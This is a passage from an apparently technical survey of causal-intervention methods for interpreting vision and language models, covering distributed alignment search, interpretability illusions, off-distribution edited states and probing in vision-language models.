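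The scores for background and shape type are hard to reconcile. The background test puts a blicket on blue, which gives a circle and a square on blue, and the expected answer is "wug". The shape test replaces a wug's triangle with a circle, which also gives a circle and a square on blue, but the expected answer is "blicket". The main difference is that the circle in the shape test keeps the triangle's red, which makes it look less like a blicket's circle. A network that classifies the background-test images as wugs 95% of the time should rarely classify the shape-test images as blickets.

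Running the source images would therefore be unlikely to produce both 95% and 68%. At least one rotation probably moved only part of the difference between base and source, and that part led to the expected answer even though the full difference would not. This may well be overfitting, since there were only 60 pairs. The sample is also too small to rank shape colour above shape type, because their scores each have a standard error of about 6 points. Running the 60 source images for each property would show how much the rotations added.

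Bunnapradist recommends a more balanced dataset, with a range of background colours and added textures. For DAS, the other properties should also vary between base and source, and the correct answer should depend on the combination of properties. For example, showing each of the three pairs of shapes on each of the three backgrounds gives nine classes. If the base is a circle and a square on yellow, and the source is a square and a triangle on blue, swapping the background should give "circle and square on blue", a class that neither image belongs to. The table shows which kinds of base-source pair reveal a swap that moves too little or too much information.

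| Background | Shapes | Correct answer after swapping the background | Swapping nothing | Swapping the entire state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different | Same | The source's class | wrong | right |
| Different | Different | A third class | wrong | wrong |
| Same | Different | The base's class | right | wrong |

Pairs in the second row are the most informative, as they were for the four fruits. Pairs in the third row test whether the swap leaves the shapes unchanged. Reporting the IIA for each row alongside the score for swapping the entire state would show whether DAS has isolated the background.

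### Variables that the images cannot tell apart

If two properties always occur together, testing a network on ordinary images cannot show which of them it uses. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with a variant of the pointer task on which Geiger and colleagues trained ResNet-18. Each image shows three handwritten digits in red or green ink: a pointer, a left digit and a right digit. Digits from 5 to 9 count as large. A small pointer selects the left digit and a large pointer selects the right one, and the network has to classify the selected digit as large or small. In the observed images, large digits are always red and small digits are always green.

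Each network passes each of the three digits through a small convolutional network that outputs a single bit, then computes its answer from the three bits. The experimenter therefore knows where the variables are but not what they represent. Each bit could encode whether its digit is large, is red, is both, or is at least one of the two. These four descriptions agree on every observed image, so $4^3 = 64$ algorithms fit the observations equally well.

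Five networks trained only on such images were 100% accurate on new images of the same kind, but they had learned to use the colour. Khanzadeh and colleagues then edited one or two properties of an image, such as recolouring the pointer and replacing the left digit. The intended algorithm, which uses the digits' size, mispredicted the networks' answers for 52% of the edited images. When at least one digit in ten had the "wrong" ink during training, accuracy on the usual images fell to 98.6%, but the intended algorithm mispredicted the answers for only 1% of the edited images.

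We can work out the failure rate by hand for edits of a single property. There are six such edits, since we can change the size or colour of each of the three digits.

- Neither edit of the unselected digit affects the answer under either algorithm, so the two algorithms agree.
- Both edits of the selected digit cause a disagreement, because each changes the answer under one algorithm and not under the other.
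- The two edits of the pointer cause a disagreement only if the left and right digits differ in size, which happens half the time.

On average, the algorithms disagree on 2 + 1 = 3 of the six edits, or 50%.

More images of the usual kind would not help. If two algorithms fit all the observations but disagree on a share $\delta$ of the edits, any set of predictions must be wrong for at least one of the algorithms on at least $\delta/2$ of the edits. Khanzadeh and colleagues put this lower limit at 36% for edits of up to two properties.

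The method for choosing edits starts with all 64 algorithms and picks the smallest intervention for which the remaining ones predict different answers. It discards those that predicted the wrong answer and repeats until the rest make the same prediction for every intervention within a set limit. In the worst case, a yes-or-no answer leaves at least half of the remaining algorithms, so separating all 64 takes at least six interventions. When edits could change up to two properties, the method never needed more than six.

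A second version of the experiment uses a continuous range of hues. It needs a tolerance because two algorithms will rarely predict exactly the same probability. For networks trained only on images in which hue varies with size, the intended algorithm's prediction was off by more than 0.05 on 32% of the edits that took less work to make.

### Image edits and internal swaps

An image edit shows whether a property affects the answer, while an internal swap shows whether a particular part of the network carries that effect. Khanzadeh and colleagues built ten "bypass" networks in which these tests lead to different conclusions. The pointer's bit gives the pointer's size correctly for 99.0% of digits whose colour and size disagree, but the rest of the network never uses it. The network gets the pointer from a second encoder, which reads the colour. A probe on the bit would therefore wrongly suggest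 that the network reads the pointer's shape.

Image edits alone correctly showed that the answer depends on the pointer's colour. They could not show that the bit was unused, because they never changed the bit separately from the image. Flipping the bit directly has no effect on the answer, which reveals the bypass to an experimenter who expects a change.

Adding internal swaps to the search did not guarantee that this would happen. All 64 algorithms predict that flipping the pointer's bit will switch the selected digit, and the method only tests predictions on which they disagree, so it never checked this assumption. In one run, it flipped the bit to make the network select the left digit. The answer did not change, which led to a false conclusion about the left digit. When the limit was two changes, every final set of algorithms made at least one wrong prediction. Twenty randomly chosen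 interventions exposed the error in 93% of these cases. An experimenter using DAS should therefore include some random pairs of images as well as pairs on which the candidate algorithms disagree.

A ViT adds another difficulty because it doesn't store each variable in a single bit. The experimenter must first learn where a variable is, so a failed swap can mean that the variable is wrong, the location is wrong or the rotation is poorly trained. Editing the image can help narrow down the cause. If recolouring a lemon changes the network's answer to "lime" but no internal swap does, the network responds to colour and the experimenter has probably missed the right tokens or coordinates. If an internal swap changes the answer but recolouring the lemon does not, the experimenter should check whether ordinary colour changes move the network's state along the swapped direction at all.

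## When a successful intervention misleads

Swapping activations along a direction can produce exactly the predicted answer even if the network never uses that direction on ordinary images. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed how this can happen in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* and called it an interpretability illusion. They tested language models, but the same algebra applies to any network, including a ViT, in which an experimenter swaps part of a state.

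### One direction with two unrelated parts

A swap along a direction $v$ can change the output only if the base and the source differ along $v$ and the later layers respond to changes along it. Both conditions hold if the network represents colour along $v$ and uses it. But as Makelov and colleagues point out, $v$ can also meet each condition through a separate part. One part is causally disconnected, meaning it varies with colour but nothing later in the network responds to it. The other is dormant, meaning the later layers would respond to it but it hardly varies across ordinary images.

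Their toy network shows this with three numbers, which can stand for a small piece of a fruit classifier. An MLP has two hidden numbers, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and a third number, $h_3$, bypasses the MLP along the residual stream. The classifier computes the score $2h_2 + h_3$ and answers "lime" if it is positive and "lemon" if it is negative. The number $h_3$ is −1 for a lemon and 1 for a lime. The number $h_1$ is always a copy of $h_3$ but doesn't affect the score, and $h_2$ is 0 for every photograph. The MLP's hidden state $(h_1, h_2)$ is therefore (−1, 0) for a lemon and (1, 0) for a lime.

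With the lemon as the base, the lime as the source, and $v = (1,1)/\sqrt2$ as the direction, the lemon's value along $v$ is $-1/\sqrt2$ and the lime's is $1/\sqrt2$, a difference of $\sqrt2$. The swap adds $\sqrt2\,v = (1, 1)$ to the lemon's state, which becomes $(0, 1)$.

| What the experimenter swaps in the MLP | Hidden state | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | −1 | lemon |
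| $h_1$, the disconnected part | (1, 0) | −1 | lemon |
| $h_2$, the dormant part | (−1, 0) | −1 | lemon |
| The direction $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ | (0, 1) | 1 | lime |
| The entire hidden state | (1, 0) | −1 | lemon |

The swap along $v$ gives exactly the score of a real lime, although swapping the MLP's entire state changes nothing. The swap along $v$ works because it adds half the difference in $h_1$ to $h_2$, giving $h_2$ a value that neither image produced. The resulting state combines the value along $v$ from a real lime with the value at right angles to $v$ from a real lemon. Only this combination is new, so checking the value along $v$ would not reveal the problem.

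For a general mixture of a disconnected unit vector $d$ and a dormant unit vector $m$ at right angles to it, let $v = \cos\theta\, d + \sin\theta\, m$. The swap then moves the state along $m$ by

$$\sin\theta\,\cos\theta\;\, d\cdot(h_s - h_b)$$

This is largest at 45 degrees, where it equals half the difference along $d$. DAS trains only on the output, so its loss does not penalize such a mixture.

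Makelov and colleagues argue that this can easily happen in MLP layers. In ViT-B/16, as in GPT-2 Small, a matrix turns the MLP's 3,072 hidden numbers into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden state are disconnected from the output. Suppose that one block writes a property into the residual stream and a later block uses it. Every MLP in between receives that property as part of its input, so its hidden numbers vary with the property, including in the disconnected dimensions. Some combination of hidden numbers would also make the MLP write the direction that the later block responds to. Both conditions are therefore likely to hold even if the MLP plays no part in the task.

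### The experiments in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for a real case in sentences such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". Wang and colleagues had already traced how GPT-2 Small completes these sentences. Four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal about whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in layers 9 to 11 use it to pick the other name. The MLP in layer 8 contributes little.

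Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find two directions for the order of the names, one in that MLP's hidden state and one in the residual stream after layer 8, both at the last token. They tested the directions on sentences with new names, objects, places and templates. Without a swap, the right name leads the wrong one by about 3.5 logits on average. The table shows the percentage of this lead that each swap removed. Above 100%, the model favoured the wrong name on average.

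| What the experimenters swapped | Lead removed (%) | Answers flipped (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MLP: entire hidden state | −8 | 0.0 |
| MLP: DAS direction | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| MLP: connected part of that direction | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| MLP: disconnected part of that direction | 0 | 0.0 |
| Residual stream: entire state | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| Residual stream: DAS direction | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| Residual stream: connected part of that direction | 127.5 | 63.1 |
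| Residual stream: disconnected part of that direction | 13.9 | 0.4 |

The MLP results resemble those of the toy network. Swapping the entire hidden state slightly strengthened the right answer, while swapping only the DAS direction removed nearly half of that answer's lead. Most of this effect disappeared when the disconnected part of the direction was removed. The direction's two parts had lengths of about 0.65 and 0.75, close to the equal mixture that the formula favours.

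Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices and still found a direction in its hidden state, with an even stronger effect. The random MLP had learned nothing about names, so the success of the swap can't show that the trained MLP represents their order.

The DAS direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect when its disconnected part was removed. "Disconnected" has a looser meaning here, because the study found no direction that all the later layers ignore. It used the three main heads that copy the name as a stand-in for those layers. These heads respond to 192 of the 768 dimensions, which contained 91% of the DAS direction's length, compared with about half for a random direction. The DAS direction also had a cosine of 0.78 with the direction to which those heads' attention is most sensitive. Still, it flipped more answers than swapping the entire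 state did, so even in this successful case the other coordinates must partly work against it.

In the second experiment, Makelov and colleagues used the larger GPT2-XL and trained a separate direction in an MLP's hidden state for each pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. Swapping the component along that direction changed the model's answer from "Paris" to "Rome". The effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of the direction, and swapping the entire hidden state did almost nothing.

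They connect this to ROME, which rewrites a fact by slightly changing one MLP's output matrix. In layers 20 to 35, they could closely imitate ROME's edits by changing the hidden state along a single direction, and these imitations also depended on a disconnected part. This would explain why other researchers had found that ROME works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. Likewise, if changing one MLP's weights makes a ViT call lemons limes, that doesn't establish that the MLP normally processes colour.

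### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept the algebra but reject the word "illusion". They argue that ordinary inputs make a layer's state vary in many directions, and that there is no reason to expect the next layer to respond to all of them. A useful direction can therefore have a disconnected part. They regard Makelov and colleagues' findings as facts about the geometry of distributed representations, which interpretability methods should be able to discover.

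Their main technical objection is that the test for illusions also classifies good directions as illusions. They treat all three hidden numbers of the toy network as one layer and swap $h_3$, which everyone agrees carries the signal. The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the direction (0, 0, 1) splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). When the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, swapping $h_3$ changes the output from 1 to 5. Swapping along the connected part alone raises the output only to 1.8, a fifth of the full change.

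That result depends on the length of the vector. The connected part has a length of 0.45, and Wu and colleagues use it as it is, whereas a subspace swap requires a vector of length 1. With the vector rescaled, the hidden state becomes (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is $2 \times 1.6 + 1.8 = 5$, so the whole effect survives. (A footnote in the reply says that rescaling would make the loss larger, but the arithmetic shows the opposite.)

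Rescaling doesn't save the test in this case, though, because the suspect direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ also keeps its full effect. The output is a single number, so all connected directions lie on one line, and swapping along that line transfers everything the output depends on. The general formula shows what the test measures. Let $r$ be the connected part of $v$ and $\Delta = h_s - h_b$. The rescaled swap along $r$ then keeps this share of the change in the MLP's output:

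$$\rho = \frac{r\cdot\Delta}{\lVert r\rVert^2\,(v\cdot\Delta)}$$

If the state moves exactly along $v$ when the property changes, $\rho$ is 1, no matter how large the disconnected part is. If the connected part is dormant, $r\cdot\Delta$ and $\rho$ are both 0. The test is therefore fairer than the reply makes it seem, as long as the experimenter rescales the vector and treats the MLP as a separate component that does not include $h_3$.

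The dispute is partly about whether to draw that boundary. Makelov and colleagues concede that the labels in their toy network are artificial, since rotating the three hidden coordinates makes the suspect direction the faithful one. In a real transformer, such a rotation would have to mix an MLP's hidden state with the residual stream. They think this mixing would make explanations worse, because attention heads and MLPs tend to have different functions.

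Wu and colleagues also question the experiments. The MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of answers in a model that gets 91.6% right, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They add that the logit measure can exaggerate small effects. For example, a swap that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half of its lead without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that several components often contribute to one signal, so three components with such an effect would together change the answer.

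The reply by Wu and colleagues is more persuasive on the factual experiment. A direction trained on one pair of facts only has to make the model give the source's answer, and many directions could do that. They recommend training DAS on many examples and testing it on others.

When they ran DAS on the name task themselves, IIA was about 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP's hidden state. Within layer 8, it rose from 11% at the input to 48% at the attention layer's output and 69% at the end. Anyone who used IIA to choose a location would therefore have picked the residual stream and traced the signal to attention, as Wang and colleagues did.

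The two groups agree on where GPT-2 handles the order of the names, but disagree about whether subspaces that cancel each other in normal operation are part of the mechanism. Wu and colleagues would find well-documented cases of such cancellation interesting as "latent causal structure". Makelov and colleagues think exact cancellation is unlikely to be the explanation, because it would have to occur in every MLP along the path, and even in a random MLP.

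It is also unclear how often the problem affects a DAS result with a high IIA on new inputs. The direction in GPT-2 Small flipped few answers, and Makelov and colleagues trained each direction in GPT2-XL for a single pair of facts. Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, also became a co-author of the conference version of the original paper. In that version, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) say their results suggest the effect is strongest when DAS overfits to a small dataset.

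### How far the residual stream helps

Makelov and colleagues recommend running DAS in the residual stream because it is a bottleneck. Everything a token passes on to later blocks is in its residual stream, so the signal cannot bypass the swap within that token. In the toy example, $h_3$ provided a bypass. An MLP's hidden state always has a bypass, because the residual connection carries the block's input past the MLP.

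The protection is weaker in a ViT if the experimenter swaps only one token. After block 8, for example, the class token's vector holds everything that token itself carries forward, but the 196 patch tokens may still carry the fruit's colour and pass it on in block 9. A single-token swap can therefore activate a dormant direction while the network's normal signal takes another route. Swapping the same coordinates in every token closes that route but raises the alignment problems described in the previous section.

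The residual stream of a ViT also has at least one disconnected direction. Every attention layer, every MLP and the class head receive only layer-normalised states. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a token's 768 numbers, so adding the same amount to all of them does not change the output. If the mean varies with colour, DAS could use this direction in the same way as $h_1$. Subtracting the mean from every state before training DAS removes this possibility.

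Near the output, many more directions become disconnected. After the last block of a classifier for four kinds of fruit, the class head depends on at most four of the class token's 768 dimensions. DAS could detect leftover colour information in the other 764 and write it into the four the head uses. The result would look like a separate colour variable, even though the network has already determined the class by then.

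A successful swap in the residual stream shows that information passes through that point, but not which attention head or MLP put it there.

### States that no image produces

The edited state (0, 1) in the toy example is off-distribution because no photograph produces it. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, studied how common such states are and when they matter. They compared edited and natural states in language models built on Llama, using three methods: adding the difference between two average states, replacing states with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and Boundless DAS. They measured the earth mover's distance, the average distance the points of one set must move to match another. With all three methods, the edited states were farther from the natural ones than two sets of natural states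 were from each other. These distances compare whole sets, so they don't give the share of edits that leave the natural distribution.

When an intervention combines coordinates from two natural states, the result can easily fall outside the range of natural states. Suppose natural states fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that among convex shapes, only a box with sides parallel to the axes contains every such combination of its points. For DAS, the box would have to line up with the rotated coordinates.

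Even a perfect swap in a vision model will often create an unnatural state. If no photograph in the dataset shows a blue banana, swapping "blue" into the representation of a banana has to produce a new combination, which is the purpose of the experiment. An unnatural state is therefore a reason to look further, and whether it is a problem depends on the claim being tested.

Grant and colleagues consider a departure harmless for most claims if it has no effect on the later layers. It can also be harmless if it stays on the right side of the network's decision boundaries. Suppose a later block uses only the sign of a colour coordinate, which is about 3 for limes and 1 for green apples. Swapping a green apple's colour into a lemon gives a lemon-shaped fruit with a value of 1, unlike any real lime. The network still outputs "lime" through its normal mechanism.

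They call a departure pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive for natural states. In their example, a layer computes three numbers from a state with four coordinates and replaces negative results with 0:

$$u_1 = 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5, \qquad u_2 = h_2 - 0.5, \qquad u_3 = h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4$$

The class is A if the sum is positive, and B otherwise. The natural states are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for B. The average A state minus the average B state is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding this to the first B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The class flips to A as intended, but only because the unit $u_3$ is now 0.5, and $u_3$ is never positive in the natural states.

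An edit can also have side effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third class, C, and a context value $c$ that the edit doesn't change. The edited state gives A when $c$ is below 0.75 and C when it is above, whereas natural states never give C when $c$ is below 1. If $c$ represented a photograph's background, an experimenter who tested the edit only on white backgrounds might miss the side effect.

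### Keeping edited states close to natural ones

To reduce these departures, Grant and colleagues add a counterfactual latent loss to DAS. For each swap, they look for natural states with the values that the edited state ought to have. Let $h_{\mathrm{CL}}$ be the average of these states and $\hat h$ the edited state. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CL}} = \tfrac12\lVert \hat h - h_{\mathrm{CL}}\rVert^2 - \tfrac12\cos(\hat h, h_{\mathrm{CL}})$$

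and training minimises $\epsilon\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CL}} + \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DAS}}$, where $\epsilon$ sets the weight of the new term. In a rerun of the Alpaca price experiment, small values of $\epsilon$ reduced the distance to natural states without lowering the IIA.

A second version of the loss compares only the swapped coordinates and doesn't use the network's output. Grant and colleagues tested it on a small network trained on artificial states with two meaningful coordinates, ten classes and 16 coordinates of noise. Compared with the usual DAS loss, the new loss reduced the distance along the meaningful coordinates from 0.032 to 0.007 and raised the IIA from 99.7% to 99.9%. It also did better when they trained the alignment on four classes and tested it on four others. That result is more informative, because the usual loss left almost no room for improvement on the original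 task.

Averaging natural states can produce an unnatural one. In the example with three units, the average of the two A states is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). All three units are then 0, so the network assigns this average to class B. Using a single matching state as the target avoids this problem, and in the Alpaca experiment Grant and colleagues generated a matching prompt for each swap.

For a ViT, the targets for a lemon with a lime's colour would come from photographs of limes. If limes usually appear among leaves, a loss computed on the whole state would also reward DAS for moving information about leaves. To avoid this, an experimenter would need photographs of limes on the same backgrounds as the lemons, or the version of the loss restricted to the swapped coordinates. Either approach would extrapolate from the work of Grant and colleagues, who tested the loss only on a language model and artificial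 data.

### Checks for image models

The table lists checks that follow from these results. "Inferred" means that the evidence for using a check on vision models comes from language models or artificial data.

| Check | Warning sign | Basis in language models | Basis in vision models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap only the connected part of the direction | Most of the effect disappears | GPT-2 | Inferred |
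| Swap the entire component | The direction changes the answer, but the entire component doesn't | GPT-2 | Inferred as a check on DAS |
| Measure the distance to natural states | Edited states are farther away than those of new images | Llama models | Inferred |
| Swap random subspaces of equal size | They work nearly as well | Random rotations in Alpaca | Sanghavi's random directions for depth probes, but not for DAS |
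| Make other edits of matched length | They change the answer as often | Inferred | The opposite push by Lepori and colleagues, along the same line |
| Test new objects and backgrounds | The swap stops working | New names and sentences in GPT-2, new prompts in Alpaca | New colour and shape vectors in ViTs, but not new backgrounds |

Swapping the entire component is the easiest check for an MLP. It needs pairs of images that differ only in colour, such as matched pictures of a lemon and a lime, although such pairs are poor for training DAS, as the previous section explained. If swapping all 3,072 hidden numbers leaves the answer at "lemon" and swapping one direction changes it to "lime", the direction probably works through a dormant part. Retraining DAS after randomising that MLP's weights would test this further.

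A plain distance can miss a dormant direction. Token states differ in hundreds of ways, so a small change in a coordinate that is normally constant may hardly affect the distance to the nearest natural state. Grant and colleagues suggest a procedure that also measures the effect on the output:

1. The experimenter finds the natural states of the intended class that are nearest to the edited state, and uses principal component analysis to find the main directions in which they vary.
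2. The part of the edited state that doesn't fit these directions is the leftover.
3. The experimenter adds the leftover to many natural states and runs the rest of the network.
4. If the outputs hardly change, the departure counts as harmless.

In the toy fruit classifier, the leftover includes the 1 in $h_2$. Adding it to any natural state raises the score by 2, which is enough to change the classification of every lemon to lime, so the procedure flags the edit. Grant and colleagues warn that the procedure is approximate and can miss effects that depend on context.

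Random subspaces are a weak control, as random directions were for Sanghavi's probes, because swapping them changes the state so little. With 8 of 768 dimensions, the edit is typically only about a tenth as long as the full difference between two states. Scaling it up to the length of the DAS edit makes the comparison fairer but may push the state far outside the natural range. A better control adds the difference between the states for two real images of the same colour, such as two limes on different tables, scaled to the length of the DAS edit. If this makes the model classify lemons as limes as often as the DAS swap does, the swap has no special connection to colour.

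Testing an edit on new objects and backgrounds can reveal overfitting and side effects that depend on context. Success on these tests doesn't rule out a dormant direction, because the MLP direction in GPT-2 Small kept its effect on new names, objects, places and templates. The experimenter should test objects and backgrounds separately, because a failure on new backgrounds alone would suggest that the edit interacts with the background.

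## Image encoders inside vision-language models

Many image encoders now serve as the first part of a vision-language model, which answers questions about a picture in words. The image encoder, usually a ViT, turns the picture into patch tokens. A connector, often a small MLP, converts these tokens into vectors of the size that the language model uses. The language model takes these vectors and the question as input and writes the answer. An edit in the encoder therefore has to pass through the connector and the language model before anyone can measure its effect on the answer.

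### From the encoder to a text answer

The language model can receive the image in two ways, and Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025) studied models of both kinds in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*. In LLaVA-OneVision 7B and InternVL3 14B, the converted vectors become image tokens in the language model's input, alongside the words of the question. In LLaMA-3.2 11B, the vectors stay outside the input sequence, and every fourth layer of the language model has a cross-attention step that computes queries from the words, and keys and values from the image.

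LLaMA-3.2's encoder also passes on the states after layers 4, 8, 16, 24 and 31, which the connector combines with the final ones. If an experimenter replaces every token after layer 20 with the source image's, the language model still receives the base image's states from layers 4, 8 and 16. This swap would always produce the source image's answer in a classifier, but it may not in LLaMA-3.2.

In models with image tokens, the image usually comes before the question, and each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. Image tokens therefore can't contain the answer to a question that follows them. This removes a recurring worry with classifiers, that a swap could succeed by copying the source's finished answer. After the language model's last layer, the image tokens have no effect on the answer, just like a ViT classifier's patch tokens after the last block.

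Suppose an experimenter changes a lemon's colour from yellow to green inside the encoder, and the model still answers "yellow". There are three possible reasons:

- The encoder doesn't hold the colour at the edited place.
- The connector drops the change because it hardly responds to the edited direction.
- The language model receives the change but ignores it, perhaps because lemons are yellow in most of its training text.

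New colour probes on both sides of the connector can narrow down the cause. If they read "green" before the connector and "yellow" after it, the connector has probably lost the edit. If they read "green" on both sides, the language model is the more likely cause.

Text answers are harder to score than class logits, but they let the experimenter ask several questions about the same edited state. After swapping the colour, the experimenter can ask "What colour is the fruit?" to test whether the edit worked, and "What shape is it?" to test whether it left the shape unchanged.

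Edits of this kind can support three claims. The weakest is that a location matters, meaning that the model's output depends on something these tokens contain. The two stronger claims, which also came up with the fruit classifier, are that a property matters and that one of its values can be exchanged for another.

### Swapping the dots of a scatter plot

Tartaglini and colleagues studied why vision-language models misread simple charts. Their benchmark, FUGU, contains 3,968 questions about 768 scatter plots, each showing 1 to 16 points as coloured shapes on an 8 × 8 grid. The questions concern the number of points, the position of one point, the distance between two, the lowest or highest value, and the mean. InternVL3 answered 69.3% correctly, LLaVA-OneVision 55.7% and LLaMA-3.2 55%. None of the three ever counted 16 points correctly.

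To locate the information in the encoder, they asked the same question about both plots in minimally different pairs. At one encoder layer at a time, they replaced one plot's tokens with the other's, swapping either the tokens at positions with dots, all the other tokens, or the entire layer. They then counted how often the model gave the correct answer for the plot that supplied the tokens.

At layer 0, swapping the dot tokens worked every time, for all models and tasks. This had to happen, because before the first attention block the swap just replaces one picture with the other, as Tartaglini and colleagues say in a footnote. In the deeper layers, which are more informative, the dot tokens lost influence relative to the full layer, while the influence of the other tokens stayed about the same or grew. Swapping the full layer worked better than swapping only the dot tokens or only the others,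 so the answer depends on dots and background together.

These swaps can help show which tokens hold the information used to answer. Because they replace everything in those tokens and the expected answer is the source's, they can't show which property changed the answer. If the red star is at (3, 4) in the base plot and (5, 2) in the source plot, swapping only the horizontal coordinate should give "(5, 4)", which is wrong for both plots. Comparing dot tokens with background tokens also requires controlling for the number of tokens swapped, because a scatter plot is mostly white and has far more background tokens than dot tokens.

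Tartaglini and colleagues attribute many of the errors to the transfer of information from the encoder to the language model. Linear probes decoded the points' coordinates from the encoder with 100% accuracy, even for coordinate combinations absent from training. Probe accuracy was lower in the language model, and it dropped sharply in LLaVA-OneVision.

However, the two sets of probes had different inputs. For LLaMA-3.2, an encoder probe took all 1,601 tokens at once, about two million numbers. The language-model probes took only the question tokens. In LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL3, the image tokens could therefore still contain the coordinates, and the language model might not have transferred them to the question tokens. Probing the image tokens just after the connector would show whether the connector loses the coordinates or the language model fails to use them.

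Tartaglini and colleagues found better evidence that reading coordinates is a weak point by putting the correct coordinates into the model's written reasoning. LLaMA-3.2 and LLaVA-OneVision then improved substantially on most of the basic tasks, though LLaMA-3.2 did not improve on distances, where its arithmetic also seems to fail. On harder tasks with up to 128 points, such as judging a correlation, the correct coordinates made all three models worse.

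They suggest that the failures reflect fundamental constraints of the architecture, partly because training on 100,000 further examples did not bring the models to ceiling. But their own results for coordinates are evidence against this, since InternVL3, with the same architecture, scored 99.2% on positions and 100% on counting after that training.

### Replacing tokens with an average

In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) used probes to choose which tokens to edit. Their inputs were diagrams of five labelled nodes with coloured arrows between them, and questions such as "What shape is node A?" Their main model, Qwen3-VL 8B, named a node's colour correctly in 95.5% of cases and its shape in 78.4%. It scored 53.9% on the direction of an arrow, where guessing gives 50%.

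Yoshida and colleagues' initial probe for the colour of node A scored 100% on some patches because it output whatever colour the patch contained, regardless of whether the node was A. They fixed this by adding training diagrams that lacked the node or edge in question, for which the correct output was "absent".

They then edited every position at which the probe beat chance. At each of these positions, they replaced the state with the average over all $N$ images of a given layout and all $T$ positions:

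$$\mu_\ell = \frac{1}{NT}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_{i,\ell,t}$$

The control edit replaced the same number of randomly chosen positions. The table gives the model's accuracy after the targeted edit minus its accuracy after the random one, in percentage points.

| Edited layer | Node shape | Edge colour | Number of nodes labelled A | Edge direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −5.5 | 0.0 |
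| Encoder, 14 | −46.7 | −4.8 | −24.4 | +0.2 |
| Encoder, 27 | −55.7 | −32.9 | −5.8 | −0.6 |
| Language model, 0 | −52.0 | −28.8 | −3.7 | −0.5 |
| Language model, 18 | −10.4 | −30.7 | −0.8 | +1.8 |
| Language model, 35 | 0.0 | 0.0 | +0.1 | −0.2 |

The large drops show that the model needs these locations. Yoshida and colleagues conclude that the signals their probes found contribute causally to the answers, but the edit can't establish that because it never uses the probe's direction. The probe only selects the positions, and averaging then erases everything there, including shape, colour, and the letter that identifies the node. Without the letter A, the model can't find the node whose shape it has to name, even if the shape is intact elsewhere.

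Replacing a state with the average also can't test an exchange of values. Every image gets the same $\mu_\ell$, whether node A is a square or a circle, so the edit specifies no new shape and predicts no particular new answer. The experimenter can only predict more errors. Suppose node A is a red square in the base and a blue circle in the source. The possible edits then make different predictions:

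| Edit to node A's tokens | "What shape is node A?" | "What colour is node A?" |
|---|---|---|
| None | square | red |
| Replace with the average | more errors | more errors |
| Swap everything | circle | blue |
| Remove only shape | more errors | red |
| Swap only shape | circle | red |

The last two edits need a direction or subspace for shape, such as one from LEACE or DAS. Only the last edit tests whether the model treats shape as a value that can change independently.

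Random positions are a lenient control because most of them show white background. The average is also mostly background, so replacing a token with it probably changes a blank token less than a token on a node. A stricter control would replace the tokens of node C in a question about node A. If accuracy stayed high, damage to nodes in general could not explain the drop from replacing node A's tokens.

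The probe for the number of edges beat chance at every position in most layers, so the targeted and random edits were identical in those layers. Yoshida and colleagues therefore replaced only the half of the positions where the probe was most accurate. This lowered the model's accuracy by 14.9 to 21.7 points more than replacing a random half did, except in the language model's last tested layer.

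The null results for edge direction are weak evidence because the model's accuracy was already close to chance and could hardly fall further. The claim that its image tokens nevertheless contain the direction is also weaker than the title suggests. Probe scores for this property stayed near the threshold in the encoder, and each layer's score is the maximum over positions. With 200 test images and pure guessing between two directions, the best of 100 independent positions would reach about 59%. The actual chance score, which could be measured by shuffling the labels, is probably lower because neighbouring patches aren't independent and the probe can also answer "absent".

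The results narrow down where the information gets lost, at least for this model. Probe accuracy was almost the same at the language model's input as at the end of the encoder, so the connector kept what a linear probe could read. Accuracy at the image tokens then changed little from layer to layer. The properties were therefore still readable from those tokens at layer 35, although by then replacing the tokens no longer affected the answers.

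### Exchanging left for right

In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) came much closer to exchanging a single value. They gave five models images of three coloured squares in a row or column and had them complete sentences such as "The color of the square to the left of the green square is". The models were Qwen2-VL in two sizes, Qwen3-VL-8B, Gemma-3-4B and Pixtral-12B.

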